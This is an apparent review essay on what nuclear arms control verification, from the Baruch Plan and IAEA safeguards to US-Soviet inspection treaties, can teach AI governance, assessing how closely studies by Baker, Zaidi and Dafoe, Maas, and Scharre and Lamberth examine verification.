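# Nuclear arms control as a case study for AI governance, and the neglect of verification

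## What verification means, and the claim that it was overlooked

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements by which states limit the development, production, possession or use of nuclear weapons. Such agreements have existed since 1963, and governments have argued throughout about how to check that other parties keep them. AI governance, the study of rules and institutions for artificial intelligence, is a much younger field. Since the mid-2010s, some of its researchers have looked for lessons in nuclear arms control. Most of them say that checking compliance is a central difficulty, but few examine how it worked in the nuclear case.

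*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sets out several resemblances that lead people to compare AI with nuclear technology. Both are dual-use, meaning the same equipment has permitted civilian uses and dangerous ones. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make uranium for a bomb, and a data centre full of AI chips can train harmless models or harmful ones. Both technologies could also do harm on the scale of whole societies, and great powers compete for the lead in both. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but the arrangement has no means of verification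 or enforcement.

Critics reply that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies build much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals, and we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This defence works well for borrowing a concept such as deterrence, which doesn't require a chip to be like a warhead. It works less well for judging whether inspectors could track AI chips as they track uranium, because chips and uranium would have to be alike in whatever respects the tracking depends on.

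A case study also supports narrower conclusions than the word "lessons" suggests. It is best at showing that something is possible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls a difficulty "manageable" if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and that system succeeded. One such case is enough to refute the claim that no government would ever let foreign inspectors near its secrets, but it doesn't show how likely governments are to do so again.

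It is also hard to tell from the record whether states complied because of verification or because of circumstances. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, note that some treaties between Washington and Moscow did little more than formalize forces the two sides would probably have chosen anyway. Where treaties did bring deep cuts, most experts think that relations had improved first. If so, states may have complied partly because they had little reason to cheat. The record of treaties in operation also leaves out those that states could not agree how to verify.

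Still, no other field offers as much material. Baker counts over 50 years of international verification and more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require it. Baker finds only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War that do, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

### Monitoring and verification

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification, as Ifft does in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement. Verification is the judgment by political leaders of whether a party is meeting that obligation. In popular usage "verification" covers both, which is harmless as long as one remembers that the judgment is a separate step.

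A Soviet radar shows why the step matters. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against missiles. It let each side build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar further inland could help run a nationwide missile defence. Each side monitored the other without inspectors, using its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, well away from the edge of the country.

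Everything up to this point is monitoring. The two states then argued over whether the radar broke the treaty. According to Podvig and Woolf, Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. The radar was in fact part of the early-warning network, and the Soviet Union had apparently chosen the site for convenience. The radar was unsuitable for running a missile defence, so the military stakes were low. The Reagan administration still pursued the matter, partly because a breach here raised doubts about Soviet compliance elsewhere. The accusation was also useful to the administration, which had just announced its own missile defence programme that was incompatible with the same treaty. American officials raised the radar in 1983 in the two states' commission for such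 disputes. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, divides a verification regime into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis of the data, evaluation of whether the other side has complied, and resolution of the dispute. The Krasnoyarsk affair involved all five. Better sensors help mainly with monitoring and analysis. They do little to fix a badly drafted clause, and evaluation remains a political act because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt.

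Governments therefore do not require verification to be perfect. The usual American standard has been the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and cancel out the advantage. Paul Nitze, who had advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States could do this. The limits of verification are partly logical. Ifft points out that inspectors may find enough evidence to say that a state is breaking its obligations, but should be careful about certifying that a state is keeping them, because they may have missed the right site or come on the wrong day.

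Baker briefly argues that verification matters because it affects states' incentives to cheat. If checks are weak, a state has less to fear from cheating. It also has more reason to cheat first, since it suspects that the others will and they are less likely to stop it in time. The argument assumes that everyone can see the checks are weak and that each state would rather cheat than be the only one to comply. Neither assumption always holds. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, brought the Soviet Union little military benefit and a long diplomatic quarrel.

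### Three families of nuclear agreements

Nonproliferation treaties aim to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear powers. All other members must do without nuclear weapons and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body founded in 1957 that inspects civil nuclear activity. The IAEA's measures, known as safeguards, track uranium and plutonium, because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Under a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, the standard kind under the NPT, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors test the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) distinguish checking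 that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete, which means looking for undeclared facilities. The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how little the system did to check completeness. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also made agreements to cap or cut their own arsenals. These agreements mostly cover missiles, launchers and bombers, and limit warheads indirectly through counting rules. The two countries verified the 1972 agreements by national technical means alone. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, added on-site inspections. According to Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*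 (2024), the two sides eliminated almost 2,700 missiles under that treaty and carried out about 850 on-site inspections. More than 1,100 inspections followed under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which dealt with long-range weapons. Under all these agreements, each side decides for itself whether the other has complied, and the two argue over disputes in a joint commission, with no outside body to rule on them.

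The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. It expired in February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no plan for arms control talks. Much of the system that AI researchers are studying therefore no longer operates.

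Test bans prohibit some or all nuclear explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning all tests, but they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The treaty they concluded in 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where remote sensors could detect them, but not underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has not taken effect because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Most of its monitoring network is already operating. Stations around the world detect tremors and sound waves in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force.

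### What Baker said was missing

Mauricio Baker published the 2023 study from Stanford University, but did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Its introduction cites three works that had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI. Matthijs Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) draws lessons for AI in weapons. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) is about the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) discusses the prospects for limiting military AI. Baker then writes that "it appears that no existing research closely investigates" the monitoring and verification side of the analogy.

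The claim is modest and easy to overstate. Baker offers the three works as examples, describes no systematic search, and hedges with "appears". The most important qualifier is "closely", because the claim would be true even if all three works discussed verification at length, as long as none of them examined how nuclear verification was done and what resulted.

The claim also concerns research on AI, and it would be false of research on nuclear weapons. Specialists had been writing about verification for decades, and Baker's account relies on a textbook about safeguards, treaty texts, histories of the negotiations and the recollections of an American chief negotiator. The knowledge existed, but nobody had brought it into research on AI. Since then, a nuclear specialist has also written for people who want to verify limits on AI (Panda, 2026, *Trust, but P(verify)*).

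### Five questions for a close study

We can use the five questions below to tell a close study of verification from a passing mention. Baker's study follows much the same order, so it does well on coverage almost by design, and the quality of its answers is the harder test.

1. Which methods did the verifiers use? "Inspections" is too coarse an answer. A team that counts missiles at a declared base, one the state has itself reported, does a different job from a team on a challenge inspection, which goes to a suspect site that need not be on any list.

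2. How did the methods fit together? Mayhew and colleagues stress that no single measure is reliable alone. A perfect count at a declared base reveals nothing about a secret one, and a satellite image may show a suspicious building without showing what is inside. Somebody has to decide which tool covers the blind spot of which other.

3. How often did the system catch violations, and how often did it miss them? An answer needs the known attempts at cheating as well as the years that passed quietly. Even then the number of misses is a minimum, because a violation that nobody ever discovered leaves no trace in the record.

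4. How did states come to accept the checks? The test ban negotiators of the early 1960s failed on exactly this point. Later negotiators sometimes found a way round. Under New START the host opened the front end of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

5. Which AI rule would the methods serve? The Congressional Research Service warns that monitoring designed for one agreement may be neither useful nor necessary for another. "Verifying AI" is therefore not yet a task. One of Baker's sample rules is that developers must stop training a large model once its ability to mount cyberattacks reaches a set level on an agreed test. A cap on the number of advanced chips in a country would call for quite different evidence. The cap resembles the control of uranium, in that inspectors could keep accounts of a physical stock.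 The training rule is closer to a test ban, because it forbids an event, but a training run does not shake the ground.

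## Historical studies of the early atomic years

Some researchers have looked for lessons in a single episode of nuclear history, usually from the late 1930s or the 1940s. In those years physicists discovered nuclear fission, the United States built and used the atomic bomb, and governments first discussed how to control it. No international body yet checked any country's nuclear activities, so researchers can learn a good deal from this period about whether rival states could agree, but not about how inspections work in practice.

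*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the years 1944 to 1951. It draws mainly on published histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and presents its findings as lessons for governing any powerful new technology. The most hopeful lesson is that a shock on the scale of the atomic bomb can turn proposals that would normally look naive into official policy. Most of the others are warnings, for example that support for such proposals may be shallow and that secrecy leads to bad decisions.

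### The plans of 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first bomb test. Bohr wanted Washington to tell Moscow about the bomb project and open negotiations, but he gave no details of how control or verification would work. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, suggested international inspections that September. In November 1945 Bush proposed a plan in stages. States would start by sharing basic science. A United Nations inspection system and a gradual exchange of information on raw materials and facilities would follow. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

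Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a detailed proposal. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group. Its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military application. States could still do research and operate power reactors, subject to licensing and inspection by the authority.

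President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The Baruch Plan of 14 June 1946 kept the outline of the consultants' scheme but returned mining and refining to private industry. Baruch also wanted an early survey of Soviet raw materials, and swift and certain punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, the veto would remain, and a UN committee would see that states complied.

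Ten members of the commission voted for the American plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the talks dragged on until the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. They ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

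Zaidi and Dafoe describe the consultants' plan as resting on an assumption that inspections were insufficient. The consultants present this as a conclusion and spend much of the plan's opening section defending it. They say they began by looking for a way to make inspection provide security. They unanimously gave up the idea after more than seven weeks of work and long discussions with a technical committee that the wartime bomb programme had set up to study inspection.

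Barnard and colleagues rejected an arrangement in which states would promise not to build atomic weapons but would go on producing fissionable material, with inspections as the only safeguard. Fissionable material is the uranium or plutonium that can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. They argued that peaceful and military work are identical, or nearly so, for much of the way. An inspector at a national plant might see the same machines and the same material in either case, and would have to guess what the government meant to do with them.

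Some of their reasons are technical. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, along every possible route, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They would need to know as much about each operation as the people running it. They would also fall behind the science, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants concluded that the controlling agency must be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it, and that it would not be if it only inspected and did no research of its own.

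The consultants gave even more weight to what they called human factors. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take on this "immense and dreary task". Foreigners prying into industrial secrets would cause resentment everywhere, probably as much in America as anywhere else. Every question would imply that the host might be cheating, and accusations of bribery and obstruction would be unavoidable.

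The consultants called national rivalry the heart of the difficulty. As long as states owned the plants, each would want more capacity as a military reserve. Each would also suspect the others of secret work, which would give it a reason to start its own.

International ownership was meant to make inspection manageable. Barnard and colleagues still called inspection a "vital" component of any system, but they looked for other measures that would simplify it. Controlling raw materials was one such measure, because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the authority would own or lease every useful deposit of both and keep surveying for new ones. Any secret national mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have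 to prove what it was for. An authority that ran plants and laboratories would also attract staff more easily than one that only policed others, and would keep up with the technology.

Later accounts can easily miss this reasoning. The March report already included inspection, and Baruch's main changes were to ownership, punishment and the veto. But *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, credits him with adding mandatory inspection to a scheme built on trust.

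Parts of the solution did not hold up. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, that would make the fuel useless for bombs, so that the authority could supply national reactors without much worry. They admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process, and other scientists criticised the idea within weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported it. Summerscales notes that uranium also proved more plentiful than expected, which made control of every mine unworkable by the 1950s.

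The argument against relying on inspection doesn't assume that denaturing works or that uranium is scarce, so the failure of those two assumptions doesn't undermine it. But it may have been too pessimistic. The IAEA later sent inspectors into nationally owned plants, which is close to the arrangement the consultants thought hopeless. However, IAEA inspectors have mainly checked states without nuclear weapons, whereas the consultants were trying to bind the great powers.

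### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. One was the order of the steps in the Baruch Plan. Henry Wallace, then Truman's commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked Moscow to give up both at once, after which the United States could walk away with the information and keep its bombs. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

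Soviet leaders also objected that inspectors would learn where the mines and plants were, which would help anyone planning to bomb them, and that openness might weaken the regime. A physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected the Americans to run any controlling body in practice. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil in general. After August 1945, he was also fully committed to building a bomb.

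American officials were less interested in a deal than their proposals suggest. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army and as a source of diplomatic pressure. Any plan of control would also probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures alone could save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five in building its own bomb.

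Few officials feared an arms race enough to make that sacrifice. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, usually said that the Soviet Union was twenty years away from a bomb, but it took only four. Secrecy rules kept scientists who expected a much earlier date from arguing the point openly. The same rules misled the military. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had only about seven by the end of that year.

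The most important cause for the study of verification is what Zaidi and Dafoe call a trade-off between transparency and security. Checks open enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They take the general argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and the history fits it well.

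But a failure with so many causes is weak evidence for any one of them. If Stalin would have refused every plan, the quality of the inspection scheme would have made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe come close to saying so. They doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the talks, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or less conflict over Europe and Asia.

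### How far Zaidi and Dafoe go into verification

The study's main text is about fifty pages long, and only a handful of short passages discuss inspection and monitoring. Zaidi and Dafoe note that outsiders can verify nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than AI development. Their summaries of the plans mention inspection without explaining how it would work. In discussing denaturing, they say that control is easier when dangerous and productive uses can be cleanly separated, an idea later writers call distinguishability. They give a paragraph to the trade-off between transparency and security, and a few lines to the Soviet fear of inspectors. They also remark that all types of monitoring were difficult in practice, and refer the reader to a chapter in another book.

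Of the five questions for a close study of verification, this paper answers one well. It explains in detail why the Soviet Union would not accept the checks on offer and why the United States did little to make them more acceptable. It names methods without describing them or discussing how they would have made up for one another's weaknesses. It reports no detection rate because no system existed. It also addresses "powerful technologies" in general, so it does not match any method to a particular rule for AI. Baker's claim that nobody had closely investigated verification therefore seems fair for this paper.

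Zaidi and Dafoe could not have given a detection rate, but they chose to leave out the consultants' argument against inspection, which had been public since 1946. Wu gave separate sections to that argument and to the UN deadlock over inspection, and also recorded that a scientific committee of the UN commission examined the technical feasibility of control in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe were instead asking who supports international control and how governments come to adopt or abandon it, and a sentence on inspection may have been enough for that purpose.

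A reader interested in AI still loses something, because several of the consultants' reasons apply to AI with little change. AI chips are also dual-use. Inspectors may fail to recognise a training method they have never seen, and the people best able to recognise it may prefer to work for the companies under inspection. Anyone who proposes to verify AI agreements by inspection should be able to answer these points, and the 1946 report is a good place to find them.

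### Szilard, spies, the NPT and safety cooperation

Hatz summarises four other studies of particular episodes. Grace (2015) examines the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the danger of an atomic bomb. Szilard urged fellow physicists to keep their fission research secret and tried to alert policymakers. Grace finds that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success. The push for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. The episode is a good source on what a few worried scientists can do, but it offers little evidence about verification, because the physicists were restraining themselves and no state had promised anything that another could check.

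Ord (2022) looks at the wartime programme that followed, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite its security. Ord draws a lesson for AI developers who would put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, counting on secrecy to preserve their lead. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and little time would remain for safety research.

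Leaks cannot replace verification, because a stolen design helps a rival catch up but does not show whether the rival is keeping a promise. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Washington knew very little about the Soviet bomb programme, and that the test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Many policymakers had opposed a system for detecting Soviet tests because they were so sure of the American lead. Soviet secrecy hid an industrial project in the same decade that American secrecy failed to protect bomb designs.

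Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), writing for RAND, compare the Baruch Plan with the NPT. They argue that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring the bomb. They conclude that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in joint restraint.

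This is plausible, but the Baruch Plan and the NPT differ in more than timing. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme, whereas the NPT let both superpowers keep their arsenals. Unsurprisingly, rivals find it easier to restrict third parties than to restrict each other. The comparison is more informative about an agreement by Washington and Beijing to keep advanced AI from others than about one that limits their own developers.

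The word "success" also needs qualifying. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the NPT at first lacked both universal membership and effective verification. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa declined to join. States can therefore conclude a treaty before they have strong ways to verify it, though it is less clear that they should, given how much Iraq later hid from inspectors.

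Unlike the other studies in this group, Ding (2024) examines cooperation that governments attempted. It covers how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides matter most. Sharing a more complex technology requires close technical cooperation, during which each side risks revealing sensitive information. Ding applies this to the idea of "permissive action links" for AI, named after the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

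Inspectors face a related problem, since they also need to get close to equipment that the host wants to protect. Safety cooperation is still easier, because a state that receives a better lock benefits directly and has a reason to help the visiting engineers. An inspected state benefits only indirectly, through the restraint of others, and has a strong reason to mislead inspectors if it is cheating. Ding's findings can help explain when rivals will let each other's experts in, but not how likely those experts are to find a violation.

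### Learning from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their history is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers not to treat the outcome as the main evidence, but to study how people received information, formed beliefs and chose strategies at the many moments within the episode.

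This reply works for some of their lessons. The record shows how Groves used privileged information to win arguments, and that would be true even if the talks had succeeded. But the moments within an episode are not separate cases, because they involve the same few officials, with the same rivalry and the same bad information. Ten examples from Truman's government show how that government worked, but they are weaker evidence about other governments.

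The surviving sources also introduce bias. Zaidi and Dafoe say they concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about Soviet policy. Yet their most important claim about verification, that Moscow would not have tolerated any adequate scheme, is about Soviet leaders. They also list many differences between the 1940s and the present, including the then-recent memory of a world war, and call the lessons of any such history "circumscribed". But they state some lessons more boldly, for example that secrecy "will play a central role" in governing powerful technologies.

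According to Hatz, Ord makes the more general point that history never shows what would have happened otherwise. Adding cases helps somewhat, and an obvious one is the later history of on-site inspection. Stalin would not accept inspectors on Soviet territory in 1946, but in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans inspect its missile sites under the INF Treaty. Whatever made inspection unacceptable was therefore not a permanent feature of the Soviet state. The country now had a different leader and a nuclear arsenal to match the American one, and the inspectors would examine a limited class of missiles instead of an entire atomic industry. We cannot learn which of these changes mattered most by studying only the 1940s.

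## Comparative studies of arms control for military AI

Researchers who compare many treaties, rather than relying on one episode, can ask which conditions recur when arms control works and which are missing when it fails. Several studies do this for military AI, meaning AI that armed forces use in weapons, planning or command. Some look beyond nuclear weapons to poison gas, submarines and landmines, which gives them more cases but less room to explain how anyone checked compliance in each.

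### Norms, experts and accidents

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons, one of which is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. The NPT is an example, since a government that considers building a bomb outside it faces heavy international disapproval. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a similar stigma could attach to dangerous uses of AI but would come under more pressure. Much of AI is easy to copy once somebody has paid for the initial research, whereas disapproval never had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone, because they are hard to copy.

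Maas also argues that "epistemic communities", organised networks of experts with shared knowledge and aims, can bring about arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms in world politics, and want AI researchers to help lead similar work. McNamara cautions that nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, whereas AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests, and the money at stake may distort their advice.

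The remaining lesson is about "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from the design of a complex system, when small faults combine in ways its operators did not foresee. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to them, and concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control", in which a person keeps real authority over the use of force, are largely inadequate.

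In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Procedure required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he declared a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz take the story as evidence that human control prevents disasters. It also supports Maas's argument, because the outcome depended on one officer ignoring the rules. An inspector might be able to confirm that a person has to approve each strike, but not that the person would notice a mistake. A state could therefore comply fully with a rule on human control and still cause a catastrophe.

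None of Maas's three lessons is about verification, and the article's abstract mentions neither monitoring nor inspection. Norms and expert communities help explain why states might want an agreement, but not how one state would find out that another had broken it. Maas concludes that there are "key differences" between the two cases, but that anyone pursuing arms control for AI should understand the nuclear lessons.

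Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argues that governments can now only manage the race, and that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve choosing and attacking targets. A ban on autonomous weapons would miss those uses. Geist wants AI and robotics researchers to develop a security culture, monitor AI weapons technology and prepare the ground for "Track II" diplomacy, meaning talks between people who do not represent their governments. This informal monitoring would not be verification, because there is no agreement yet to check the researchers' findings against. It could still help later negotiators, but researchers outside government are unlikely to see much of a secret weapons programme.

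McNamara adds two ideas from the Cold War. The first is strategic stability, under which the great powers would adopt common safety principles for AI, much as the superpowers agreed to manage their arms race. The second is Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in which one power would make a voluntary concession and then persistently press the others to match it. McNamara suggests the European Union as a likely first mover, since it puts less weight on military advantage than the United States, China or Russia and would gain from a slower race. GRIT can begin without a treaty, which is attractive when relations are bad. But a rival has little reason to match a concession it cannot see, so GRIT only postpones the problem of verification.

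McNamara writes only a few sentences about verification. He says governments can track the chips that companies use to train AI models, as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and could license developers as they license nuclear energy. McNamara cites Baker's study, which had appeared nine months earlier, but does not explain how the tracking would work or how well it worked for uranium, even though the comparison between uranium and chips is the part that most needs an argument.

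### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest comparison. It lists more than forty attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) restates the argument and covers computing hardware in more detail.

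They count arms control as successful if it restrains what states do, and think that success depends on whether control is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and threats to political stability. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have been more willing to give up chemical weapons because they are less useful. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

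Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- The agreement must be clear. In the Second World War "no gas" was a line that both sides could recognise. Limits on bombing allowed some targets and not others, and they broke down.
- States must be able to comply. Maritime law required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the safety of the crew. A submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and had no room for extra people.
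- States must be able to verify that others comply.
- The fewer states an agreement needs, the better. Washington and Moscow could settle most Cold War treaties between themselves.

Military AI is hard to define clearly enough for arms control. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", which would have left it unclear whether an army could use railways. They expect states to have more success with bans on particular uses. Those bans also need better definitions. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), policymakers and AI researchers still do not distinguish well between conventional autonomous weapons and those that run on modern AI, and existing treaties do not distinguish them at all.

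Military AI is also hard to control because so many countries and companies can use the technology. Scharre and Lamberth note that many people once expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, but there are only nine. They credit the NPT, but say it succeeded because nuclear weapons are difficult to build. A similar arrangement for missile technology has struggled as drones have spread.

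They therefore choose the industrial-age weapons of about 1900, rather than nuclear weapons, as their closest historical parallel. This is a modest choice, given that Hatz lists fire, climate change and first contact with aliens among the other things people have compared AI to. It is also useful, because states did control some applications of chemistry and the internal combustion engine without controlling chemistry or engines themselves. The parallel is weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, because people worry about the underlying technology as well as particular weapons made from it.

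Scharre and Lamberth's framework is useful as a checklist but predicts outcomes poorly. They say that simple bans work better than complicated rules, but note that the American and Soviet missile treaties succeeded with very complicated rules, because they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. That explanation is probably right, but the framework has so many conditions, with no weights attached, that some combination will fit almost any outcome. Podvig and Woolf's objection about missile treaties also applies to Scharre and Lamberth's ratings of success, since states may have shown restraint for reasons other than the agreements.

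The conditions can also conflict, so negotiators who make an agreement more feasible may make it less desirable. For example, a ban on every version of a weapon is clearer and easier to check than a ban on some versions, but it requires states to give up more military value.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, gives politics a larger role. It concludes from a century of treaties that verification is possible but requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable, and that the period when this condition was met has ended. However, the trust required depends partly on the method of verification. The conclusion fits the inspections of the late 1980s and 1990s better than the agreements of 1972, which each superpower could check by national technical means without the other's permission.

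### Verification as one condition among several

Scharre and Lamberth draw on two earlier lists of what makes arms control succeed, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, neither list includes verification, so adding it improves on both. They add it because they think states keep agreements mainly for fear that others will respond to a violation in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars by the political scientist James Morrow, in which a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate the rules too.

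A state can only respond to violations that it notices. In wartime it usually notices them, because a gas attack or a sunken passenger ship is hard to miss. A change to the software in a missile is much easier to hide, so we can infer little from Morrow's evidence about how reciprocity would work for limits on AI development in peacetime.

In the historical cases, formal verification is not closely associated with success. Neither the 1899 ban on expanding bullets nor the 2002 agreement between the United States and Russia to reduce their nuclear arsenals had a verification system, and Scharre and Lamberth rate both as successful. They give the NPT, which has inspections, the slightly lower rating of "generally successful, with some exceptions". Their explanation is that states need some way of observing each other, such as satellites, intelligence or open shipyards. This is sensible, but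 they offer no way to test it. Their summary table has columns for whether each agreement was legally binding, its type of rule, its motivation and its success, but none for verification.

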